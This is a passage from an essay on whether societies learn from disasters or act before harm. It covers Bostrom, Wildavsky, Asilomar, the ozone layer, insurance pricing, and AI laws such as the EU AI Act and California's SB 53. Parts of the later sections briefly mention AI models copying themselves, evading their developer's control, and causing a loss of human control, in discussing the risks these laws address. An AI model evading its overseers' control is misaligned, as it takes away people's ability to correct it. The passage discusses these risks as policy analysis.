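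Tinsley wrote in 2023 that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow near misses. Kroll and colleagues argue that people knew about the hazards behind disasters such as Chernobyl and Challenger but failed to act on them for social, political and economic reasons, so it is a misconception to see these disasters as freak accidents. If so, people often have the relevant experience but fail to use it. However, both claims look back from disasters, which makes the warnings seem clearer than they were. Large organizations also receive many warnings about things that never go wrong, and one would have to count these false alarms to know how useful the warnings were.

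### How organizations learn and forget

An organization can learn more from experience than an individual because it can investigate, keep records and train people who were not there. Madsen and Desai (2010) studied how well this works among companies and government agencies that launch rockets into orbit, an industry in which failures are frequent and hard to hide. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, 426 of more than 4,600 launches across nine countries between 1957 and 2004 failed. Organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not. Madsen and Desai found little evidence that organizations learned from success.

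They also estimated how quickly the benefit of experience faded. After a year, organizations had kept 89 percent of what they learned from failures but only 34 percent of what they learned from successes. At that rate, an organization would lose half of what it learned from a failure in about six years. "Learned" here refers to the effect that past launches had on the chance of later failure, since nobody measured what engineers remembered.

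This is good evidence that organizations learn something from failure, but rocket launches are close to an ideal case for such learning. About one launch in eleven failed, the failures were obvious at once, and most rockets carried no people. The study could also detect learning only in organizations that launched again.

Haunschild and Sullivan studied a safer industry, US airlines, using accidents and less serious incidents from 1983 to 1997. They sorted the causes into 23 categories and measured how varied each airline's causes had been over the previous three years. Airlines with more varied causes later had fewer accidents and incidents. When the variety of causes within individual events rose by one standard deviation, the rate fell by about 0.9 per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of about 4.

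An airline executive described two events at the airline that at first seemed unrelated. One of its pilots took off without de-icing the plane and had an accident. Within a year, a maintenance crew checked another plane's engines and forgot to put the covers back, so both engines lost their oil in flight. The airline then realized that both the pilot and the crew had been hurrying to get a flight out on time. If the first accident had been the only one, the airline could have blamed the pilot and looked no further.

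Having had many problems of one type reduced later problems of that type only for accidents with a single cause. The benefit of variety was also mostly limited to airlines with few types of aircraft, while airlines with mixed fleets seemed to learn more from other airlines' experience and from better technology. So even in an industry that investigates its accidents carefully, an airline can have the same type of problem repeatedly without getting better at preventing it.

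The airline data fit best when Haunschild and Sullivan counted only events from the last three years and gave the oldest year a third of the weight of the most recent. This is consistent with lessons fading, but it isn't strong evidence that airlines forget after three years, because other ways of counting past events gave similar main results.

Organizations can lose the lessons of a failure or never learn them. People who remember an accident retire, and their successors learn the rule without the reason. Desai pointed out that managers sometimes respond to a failure by firing people or replacing the entire workforce, which removes those who know most about what went wrong. Engineering X's *Learning from failures in complex systems* notes that officials routinely say after a disaster that it must never happen again, yet organizations often fail to learn from their many less famous failures.

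A precaution that works also prevents the incidents that would show it is needed. After 20 years without a fire, a building's sprinklers still need maintenance, but a manager who cuts the maintenance budget will very likely see no fire the next year either. By the arithmetic above, a manager who raises the yearly risk of disaster from 0.1 percent to 1 percent still has a 90 percent chance of a clean record over ten years, and could be promoted for saving money in that time.

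### Bostrom's argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this reasoning to the worst possible disasters in *Existential Risks* (2002). He defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or to permanently and drastically limit what it could become. Trial and error fails for such risks because after an existential disaster "there is no opportunity to learn from errors." Bostrom concluded that people must foresee new types of threat and be willing to pay to prevent them before they cause any damage.

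Bostrom also thought that existing institutions and habits would be a poor guide to existential risks, because people had developed them by dealing with dangers they could survive, such as fires, wars and epidemics. Nobody has witnessed an existential disaster, which makes the risk hard to take seriously. Since a country that prevents one also protects everyone else, each country has a reason to leave the expense to others.

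For human extinction, a clean record may not provide even weak evidence of safety. The inspector could lower the higher estimate from 50 to 45 percent because the inspector would have been around to notice if any plants had exploded. But everyone able to check the record for human extinction will find it clean, whether the yearly risk is 0.1 percent or 1 percent. Bostrom, Milan Ćirković and Anders Sandberg later called this effect an "anthropic shadow". Philosophers still disagree about how to reason in such cases.

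Trial and error fails for these risks, but it doesn't follow that foresight succeeds. People who predict unprecedented disasters get no feedback either, so they can be wrong for decades without finding out. They may spend heavily to prevent something that was never going to happen. They may also do harm. Bostrom was willing to consider pre-emptive force against a country as a last resort, but Hobbes worried that anticipation can start the war it is meant to prevent.

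### The case for trial and error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky attacked the idea of demanding safety in advance, which he called "trial without error". People usually discover the effects of a new thing by using it, so if they may do only what they can first prove harmless, they can do almost nothing. Existing dangers then continue, including those that the new thing would have reduced. For example, a regulator who keeps a good drug off the market also causes deaths, although nobody can identify the victims.

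Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, predicting and preventing particular dangers, from resilience, the ability to cope with dangers after they appear and recover from them. Most predicted dangers never arrive, and many actual dangers surprise everyone, so money spent guarding against a specific threat is often wasted. General resources such as wealth, knowledge and good hospitals are useful even against threats that nobody thought of. Wildavsky still favored anticipation where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it.

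The studies of rockets and airlines support much of this. Failures did make organizations safer, and the organizations probably could not have learned as much by thinking about rockets without launching them. But someone has to bear the harm from each error. One country can avoid most of that harm while others suffer it, as the United States did with thalidomide, but the world as a whole cannot.

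The philosopher Robert Goodin had raised another objection in 1980, while writing about nuclear power. He argued that trial and error is appropriate only if people have good reason to expect small errors that they will notice and be able to correct quickly. Wildavsky replied, in effect, that nobody can meet such conditions in advance, and that many small trials are the best way to keep errors small. This is a fair answer when a technology can start small, but a much weaker one when the first serious failure could be very large.

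### Resilience and AI

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will take decades to change the economy, as electricity and the internet did, because companies and institutions adapt slowly even when the technology improves suddenly. They recommend addressing catastrophic risks mainly through resilience, while also working to reduce uncertainty about what those risks are. Resilience here means strengthening defenses that help whatever the source of an attack, such as software security and disease outbreak detection.

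Their examples are errors that people could survive and correct. Epic, a medical software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases, partly because one signal it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In the "flash crash" of 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within the hour, and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new limits, including circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast.

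Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. This is a serious argument against acting on every frightening forecast, but if AI turns out not to be normal, relying on recovery could be a much worse mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing what they see as the median outcome and have not tried to put probabilities on the alternatives. The median is the wrong measure for rare disasters, because the median outcome of a 1 percent yearly risk over 20 years is that nothing happens.

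Resilience also requires some foresight. A hospital needs spare beds before an epidemic, and a bank needs backups before a cyberattack. But these precautions don't require an accurate prediction of how the harm will come about, which is an advantage when experts disagree as much as they do about AI.

### Which harms people can learn from

Wildavsky is right about harms that are fairly common, easy to notice and limited in size, such as a chatbot giving bad cooking advice or inventing court cases. Developers will find out about such faults sooner from users than from theorists, and a rule that made them prove before release that a system had no faults would probably do more harm than good. Airliner crashes are far worse for the people involved, but airlines can still learn from them because they fly so often and the rest of the industry survives each accident.

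Trial and error works badly for harm that builds up slowly or has no obvious cause, as with cinchophen, even if the damage is reversible. An AI system that made slightly biased decisions about loans or medical care could do this kind of harm. Ordinary experience won't reveal it, so someone has to look for it with good records and a comparison group.

Bostrom is right about harm that nobody could recover from, such as an engineered pandemic that killed most people or a permanent loss of human control over AI. Resilience can lower the chance that a smaller disaster grows into one of these, but it can't help afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that such outcomes are too speculative to justify drastic action. Their objection depends on how likely these outcomes are, which a record without disasters does little to settle.

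Many of the hardest cases are dangers that might first appear as a warning shot, an incident small enough to survive that reveals a much larger danger. If AI produces warning shots, people could learn about an irreversible harm from a reversible one. For that to happen, the small event must have the same cause as the large one, people must have enough time to respond before the large one, and they must be willing to treat the small event as a near-disaster. None of these conditions is guaranteed, and the Atlantis launch shows how easily people can fail to treat a near-disaster as one.

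Experience also helps less when people cannot undo the decision that exposes them to harm. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can switch it off when something goes wrong. But if the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can copy them and the company cannot get them back. It can apply what it learns from people's use of that model only to later models.

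## Precautions taken before anyone was hurt

In the early 1970s, before anyone had been hurt, molecular biologists put off experiments they badly wanted to do because they realized they might soon be making dangerous new microbes. A microbe that escapes from a laboratory and spreads is about as hard to recall as a published AI model.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University combined DNA from a monkey virus that can cause cancer with DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg planned to put the new molecule into living *E. coli*. According to Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, he dropped the plan after another biologist, Bob Pollack, raised concerns and Berg talked to colleagues. The following year Herbert Boyer told a scientific meeting about a much easier method that could combine DNA from any two organisms. Scientists at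 the meeting voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks.

Berg chaired the academy's committee, which published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*). One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The committee admitted that its concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile research. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

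In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, to decide whether to end a pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) recommended that most of the work resume, with four levels of safeguards matched to the estimated risk. The lowest level required little more than lab coats and no eating at the bench, while the highest required air locks, showers and filtered exhaust air. Riskier experiments also had to use weakened bacteria that could not easily survive outside the laboratory. The statement recommended postponing a few experiments, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The rules were to be strictest at the start and to change as people learned more. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on these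 recommendations and made following them a condition of its funding. Companies followed them voluntarily.

This is a clear case of anticipation by the three questions used earlier to tell foresight from reaction. The biologists named the harm they feared, and no recombinant organism had caused it. Even if the harm is defined more broadly as infection by laboratory microbes, which was an old problem, past harm is unlikely to have prompted them to act, because Grace found that laboratories had hardly dealt with the hazards of natural microbes by 1975. The biologists also feared that the government would regulate them if they did not regulate themselves, and this was another motive.

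The scientists who signed the 1974 letter were probably wrong about the danger. Berg wrote in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004) that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health, and that those who had seen no risk were right. James Watson, one of the signers, soon changed his mind and voted against the conference statement. Grace thinks it is unclear whether the others should have known better at the time. Even a small chance of a new epidemic can justify a pause. It is also unclear how well the safeguards would have worked, since the weakened *E. coli* was hardier than its makers believed.

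### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs are stable enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules, because it comes free again after destroying each one. Ozone blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. At the time, nobody had measured any loss of ozone from CFCs or found anyone who had become ill because of it.

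The 1978 US ban on CFCs in most aerosols covered about half of the country's CFC consumption. Sweden and Norway also banned CFCs in aerosols, but Britain, France and Italy did little. *The Reality of Precaution* (Fabry and Garbasso 2014), a summary of the book of the same title, reports that US consumption of the two main CFCs fell by about 45 percent between 1974 and 1985, while European consumption rose by 10 percent. The US was clearly acting on an anticipated risk, and the ban was fairly cheap because manufacturers could switch to other propellants or pump sprays.

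In March 1985 governments signed a convention on protecting the ozone layer, which committed them to research and cooperation but not to any cuts. Two months later British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. In September 1987 governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Although the protocol followed the discovery of the ozone hole, Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, later maintained that the negotiators had relied on the theory that CFCs destroy ozone and had set the hole aside because nobody could yet explain it. Fabry and Garbasso also note that the link between CFCs and the hole was still speculative, though they say the discovery attracted a great deal of attention from policymakers.

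Europe provides the best evidence that the discovery of the ozone hole influenced policy. European governments had known about the theory for as long as the United States had, yet their CFC consumption rose over eleven years, and they agreed to large cuts only after the discovery. Other things had also changed. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. Governments would probably have agreed to some kind of protocol without the hole, but it would probably have been later or weaker. By the time they agreed in 1990 to phase out CFCs completely, scientists had shown that CFCs were causing the hole.

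The Montreal Protocol was partly a reaction and partly a precaution if the harm is damage to the ozone layer, but it was closer to pure precaution if the harm is skin cancer, because nobody was counting victims. Either way, governments acted on a measurement made long before most of the injuries would have occurred.

### The Air Commerce Act

President Calvin Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act in May 1926. It made the Department of Commerce responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft, setting traffic rules and running lighted airways. Aircraft manufacturers and operators had lobbied for the law for years. Because anyone could buy a surplus military plane and sell rides in it, the public was afraid to fly, and banks and insurers were wary of the business.

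The act is a mixed case, and a weaker example of foresight than the other two, because flying had already killed people. Stunt flyers had killed themselves, their passengers and people on the ground, and more than 30 pilots had died flying the mail. People sometimes cite the act as an industry asking for safety rules before a disaster, but the United States had avoided a great airline disaster mainly because it had hardly any airlines. The rules would probably have come anyway, since the industry wanted them for commercial reasons and European governments had begun licensing pilots and aircraft several years earlier. The act is a better example of an industry that expected to gain from regulation, because careful operators wanted to be rid of reckless competitors and the government would pay for the beacons.

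### What made early action possible

The ozone case had the best theory, because chemists could test each step of the reaction in a laboratory. The biologists had much less evidence, and admitted that their first estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive". But their field was small, and most people in it depended on the same few sources of money. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six cases resembling AI development in which private actors had limited a technology's dangers with little government involvement. Such efforts seemed more likely when the field was small, respected scientists supported them, and the government looked ready to step in.

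Affordable alternatives also helped, because people accept a precaution much more easily when they can continue the activity in another form. Biologists could continue most of their research in better laboratories with weakened bacteria, and most uses of spray cans didn't require CFCs. The pause in DNA research was also temporary, and NIH loosened its guidelines as evidence of safety accumulated.

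Berg doubted that the Asilomar model would work for later controversies such as stem cell research, where people disagreed about ethics and had more money at stake. The scientists of 1975 agreed before a settled opposition formed. They also left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans, which would have been harder to agree on. Grace compared Asilomar with efforts to prepare for advanced AI and found that both involved new and complex risks, but that the biologists' experiments were already possible, while the dangers from AI were expected to be fifteen or more years away. That difference has since shrunk. Frontier AI also has few developers, but they compete for far more money than the biologists did, and a substitute for a more capable model is harder to find than the pump spray that could replace an aerosol can.

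### Europe, America and 2,878 risks

Three famous cases can show that people sometimes act on a risk before anyone is hurt, but not how often. In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) used a random sample of risks to test the common view that Europeans regulate in advance and Americans wait for harm. They collected nearly 12,000 entries from 403 published lists of risks and removed duplicates and entries that did not fit, which left 2,878 different risks. They drew 100 of these at random and scored which side had regulated each one earlier and more strictly in every year from 1970 to 2004.

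The United States was more precautionary on 36 risks and Europe on 31. The two were equal on 21, and the researchers could not score the other 12, which included jogging and the deaths of chief executives. The average difference was not statistically significant. Europe showed some sign of becoming modestly more precautionary relative to the United States after about 1990, but trends varied from risk to risk, and most commonly the relative positions did not change.

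Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe*, concluded that precaution depends more on the particular risk than on the national system. Europe banned growth hormones in beef that American regulators considered safe, and later accepted trade penalties of up to about $100 million a year to keep the ban. But the United States was more cautious about blood, turning away donors who had spent more than three months in Britain between 1980 and 1996 in case they carried the human form of mad cow disease. No study had yet shown that people could catch the disease from blood, though a few British patients later did.

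This is good evidence against the idea that national character explains precaution. But it is much weaker evidence about whether precaution comes before harm, because the scores only compare two regulators with each other. If both waited for deaths and the United States then acted a year sooner, the United States would still be scored as more precautionary.

### False alarms

If people often act before there is proof, they will sometimes act against dangers that do not exist. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched the literature and interviewed experts for cases that somebody had called a false alarm, and found 88. They accepted a case as genuine only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence showed with high confidence that the risk was not there. Only four passed.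 A later chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, lists all 88, which divide as follows:

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| People raised an alarm but regulators did not act | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
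| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three genuine false alarms were warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiating food, and a US decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid warranted precautions.

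That conclusion is too strong. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the study had labeled many highly uncertain risks as real, such as by treating a reported statistical association as a proven cause. The 32 undecided cases are a bigger problem, because if all of them turned out to be harmless, there would be 36 false alarms and 28 real risks. Also, the sample consists of complaints, so it can't show what share of all precautions are mistaken. The restrictions on recombinant DNA are not on the list, although by Berg's account they were aimed at a danger that did not exist. Still, the study shows that many popular stories of overreaction are wrong. Ozone depletion is among the 88 because critics were calling it a false alarm as late as 1994.

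The 1976 swine flu vaccination program shows that acting on a false alarm can be expensive and may harm people. In January twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and experts advised President Gerald Ford to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials stopped the program because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases of the syndrome, six of them fatal. The epidemic never came, and the federal government spent over $100 million on the program and another $83 million on compensation.

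The biologists and the CFC regulators restricted the uses that worried them most and allowed others to continue. They did not demand proof of absolute safety in advance, which is the kind of rule Wildavsky objected to. The Globalist's *Risk and Precaution* raises the same objection, using the example of how such a rule would have affected electricity and engines in 1850.

### The Collingridge dilemma

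David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a new technology is easy to change, but nobody can yet know enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission on cars in the early twentieth century, which thought the most serious problem was the dust they raised from unpaved roads.

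The biologists and the ozone negotiators each faced one side of this dilemma. The biologists acted when control was easy, but they misjudged the danger. The negotiators had much better evidence, but by then CFCs had been in use for half a century, and the ones already in the air would remain there for decades.

Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to correct if they prove wrong, rather than relying on better forecasting, which he did not think would solve the problem. This means watching for errors and keeping alternatives available. In 1976, one of the government's vaccine advisers similarly suggested making the swine flu vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The head of the Center for Disease Control thought distributing it after such a sign would take too long, and he might well have been right if the epidemic had come.

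### Substitutes for experience

When people must act before harm occurs, the most useful evidence is a theory whose steps others can check, as they could with the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer. Theories about how an AI system might escape human control are harder to check, because nobody fully understands why these systems behave as they do.

Tests can replace some of the missing experience. The Asilomar scientists insisted that researchers rigorously test weakened bacteria before relying on them. AI developers similarly run capability tests, which measure whether a model can do something dangerous before anyone uses it for that purpose. In a 2024 study by the research organization RAND, teams playing terrorists planned a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference to their plans. This was useful evidence about the models of the time, but weak evidence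 about later ones or about what a more patient team might have achieved. A dangerous result is more informative than a safe one, because a model may have abilities that the testers failed to draw out.

Comparisons with similar cases are quicker, but they depend on choosing the right case. The swine flu experts could draw on the epidemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968, and on theories that epidemics came in regular cycles. The outbreak at Fort Dix seemed to fit all of them.

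### How insurers price what has not happened

Insurers have to price danger, lose money if they get it wrong, and can require safer behavior as a condition of coverage. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) describes how fire insurers encouraged brick buildings in eighteenth-century Philadelphia, property insurers paid for safety standards for electrical equipment, and car insurers funded crash ratings and lobbied for airbags. Most of these efforts followed losses, but Trout argues that insurers can also price dangers with little history. In the 1970s, they estimated that a serious nuclear accident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be roughly right. The estimate in a government report was once in 20,000.

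The comparison may make the insurers look better than they were. Hansen and Tickner report that a 1975 government study put the chance of an accident like Three Mile Island between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 reactor-years, a range that includes the insurers' figure. Trout also works for a company that sells AI insurance, though he did the research before joining it. Skeptics such as Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff think liability insurers are unlikely to price AI coverage in a way that makes companies safer. Insurance can make customers more careless, and an insurer may find it cheaper to pay for lawyers than for safety. Trout agrees that the market won't work well without government help.

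The United States already requires most insurers to estimate their losses from a kind of attack that has never happened. Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program in 2002, after the September 11 attacks had cost insurers $32.5 billion and many had stopped covering terrorism. Under the program, the government shares the largest losses. Each year the Treasury also describes a hypothetical attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centers in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. Responding has been compulsory since 2017 for all but small insurers, and at least 90 percent do so.

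In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose doing the same for AI. Officials would write detailed scenarios, such as a financial meltdown set off by AI, and insurers would estimate the losses. Carpenter et al. argue that this would build expertise, reveal precautions people could take immediately, and make the least plausible fears less persuasive. The terrorism program costs $4 million to $7 million a year, so a trial would be cheap.

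*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper, gives the reasoning behind the proposal. It divides possible disasters into those that have happened, those people have imagined but not seen, and those nobody has imagined. An analyst who uses only past losses in effect gives the last two groups a probability of zero. Writing scenarios moves disasters out of the unimagined group, and underwriters can then estimate how likely and costly each one is. The paper recommends keeping the scenario writers and the underwriters independent of each other.

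To set a price, insurers need to estimate both how much they would lose in a given attack and how likely it is. The terrorism exercise covers only the loss. In one modeled attack on nuclear power plants, the losses exceeded $240 billion. If such an attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $240 million a year. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, it is $2.4 million. Insurers can estimate the damage from what they know about buildings, wages and medical bills, but the probability is harder to estimate because they can't derive it from that information.

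Insurers may also refuse to risk their own money. According to Trout, OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy enough coverage, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) urges governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. An estimate given in a government survey is less useful than the price of an actual policy, because no insurer loses money if the estimate is wrong. For the worst outcomes, such as a permanent loss of human control, no insurer could pay the claim, so none has a financial reason to get the probability right.

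## AI laws passed before harm and after it

Legislators can require a precaution without estimating the cost of the disaster they fear. Since 2021, governments and legislators in Europe and the United States have proposed some AI rules to prevent harms that had not yet occurred, and others after AI systems had hurt people. The table applies the three earlier questions to nine of these measures.

| Measure | First proposed | Stated reason | Had that kind of harm occurred? | Would it have come anyway? | Result |
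|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models | May 2022; strictest duties 2023 | Actual or foreseeable large-scale harm | Bias and disinformation yes; AI-assisted mass-casualty weapons no | Yes | Mostly anticipatory |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | February 2024 | Weapons of mass destruction, major cyberattacks | Not on that scale | It did | Anticipatory |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | Catastrophic misuse or malfunction | Not on that scale | It did | Anticipatory |
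| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | Mass deaths or vast damage | Not on that scale | It did | Anticipatory |
| US executive order on access before release | Spring 2026 | Security risks of the most capable models | Cyberattacks yes; a disaster caused by such models no | Probably | Mostly anticipatory |
| US export-control order on two Anthropic models | June 2026 | National security | As above | Probably | Mostly anticipatory |
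| California's SB 243 on companion chatbots | January 2025 | Suicide and self-harm, especially among minors | Yes | Probably not so soon | Reactive |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act on sexual images | June 2024 | "Known exploitation", in the act's full title | Yes | Probably not | Reactive |
| EU ban on sexual deepfake systems | Early 2026 | Widespread use of "nudification" apps | Yes | Probably later | Reactive |

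Whether a law came before or after harm sometimes depends on how broadly the harm is defined. When California passed SB 53, criminals were already using chatbots to help with cyberattacks. But the bill's drafters were worried about incidents that kill dozens of people or do a billion dollars in damage, and no AI system had caused one.

The dates are the best evidence that European lawmakers acted with foresight. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, according to the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments. The proposal sorted AI systems by what people used them for, so general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, did not fit any category. In May 2022 the French government, which was chairing the Council, suggested duties for providers of general-purpose systems that others might put to high-risk uses (Open Future's *French presidency proposal to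 include GPAI in scope* (2022) has the text). OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the Council adopted its position on the act six days later, too soon for ChatGPT to have been why it included general-purpose systems.

ChatGPT affected the later drafting of the EU AI Act. Its popularity surprised EU legislators, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). The European Parliament wrote its own requirements in June 2023, and negotiators settled the final version that December after a 36-hour session. By showing legislators what the technology could do, a popular product drew the same kind of attention as the disasters Birkland described as focusing events.

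The European Commission's *Recital 110*, the act's official explanation of these duties, refers to "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects. It lists help with making weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves and loss of human control, as well as more familiar problems such as discrimination. Gstrein and colleagues see the act as a significant shift from reactive to proactive regulation, but doubt that officials will be able to enforce it well.

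### How an advance rule works

Most legislators writing AI rules that apply before any damage occurs have based them on the amount of computing a developer uses to train a model. Such rules need a starting point other than the damage, which a judge can use when deciding a case about an accident. The amount of computing is only a rough guide to what the model can do, but the developer knows it in advance and an official can check it.

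California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, it covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, but its main duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, which states the safeguards they will apply when a model reaches a given level of capability. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessment when they release a model, and every three months they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

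The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human involvement, or by evading its developer's or user's control.

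These duties apply without proof that a particular model is dangerous. Companies that use enough computing must look for dangers, and they should base their response on what they find. But each company writes its own framework, so the state is largely enforcing promises the company chose to make.

The EU's rules cover more models than California's. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Some of the evaluation must happen before the model first reaches the market, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114*. In May 2026 about 18 models were above the EU's threshold and only three were above California's, according to figures in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS. Both counts are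 probably too low, because they rely on outside estimates and developers rarely publish how much computing they use.

A threshold like this can also miss dangerous models. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, was trained with about 3 percent of the computing in California's threshold, yet on one benchmark it beat models that had been at the frontier a few months earlier. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a note in the *Washington University Law Review*, uses this example to criticize SB 1047, the earlier California bill. SB 1047 covered a new model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. One forecast put the cost of training a model that size at about $155 million in 2024 and $31 million in 2029. As prices fell, more models above the computing threshold would have fallen outside the bill, and the state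 agency in charge could not have lowered the cost threshold. The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's rules for these models, can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk without a new law.

Developers do most of the checking themselves. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the AI Office can demand documents and access to a model, order corrections, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when these powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

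Legislators have repeatedly considered making developers hire outside evaluators. CSIS found that California's legislators added this requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote, and that New York's did much the same. Illinois kept the requirement in SB 315, which it approved in 2026. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, calls for outside evaluation with exceptions, such as for models similar to one already considered safe.

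SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.005 percent of yearly revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be the equivalent of $600 million.

### Weakened before any harm

When a rule is proposed before any harm has occurred, the companies that will have to pay for it know who they are and can oppose it from the start, but the people it will save don't know who they are. SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to assess the risk of a catastrophe, take reasonable care to prevent one, and be able to shut a model down completely. Companies that rent out computing power would have had to check who their customers were.

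An early version of the bill covered any model likely to perform as well as one above the computing threshold, but legislators had removed this clause by the summer under pressure from technology companies. In August they also made much of the bill's punishment reactive by limiting most fines to violations that had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The state could still have asked a court to stop dangerous conduct earlier.

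Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models could be just as dangerous. The clause that legislators had removed would have addressed part of this objection.

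Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law a year later. It mainly requires developers to publish information, with no shutdown requirement and no duties for companies that rent out computing power.

New York's legislature passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. It barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and covered some cheaper models trained to imitate larger ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53, without the ban on release or the clause on cheaper models. But the rewrite strengthened the act in some ways, by lowering the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to 50 and adding loss of control to the list of risks.

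CSIS concludes that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones close to what companies were already doing became law. A law requiring a safety framework changes little for a company that already publishes one, so it is weaker evidence that lawmakers act on anticipated risks than its subject suggests. But the law does make it harder for the company to drop its framework when a competitor gets ahead.

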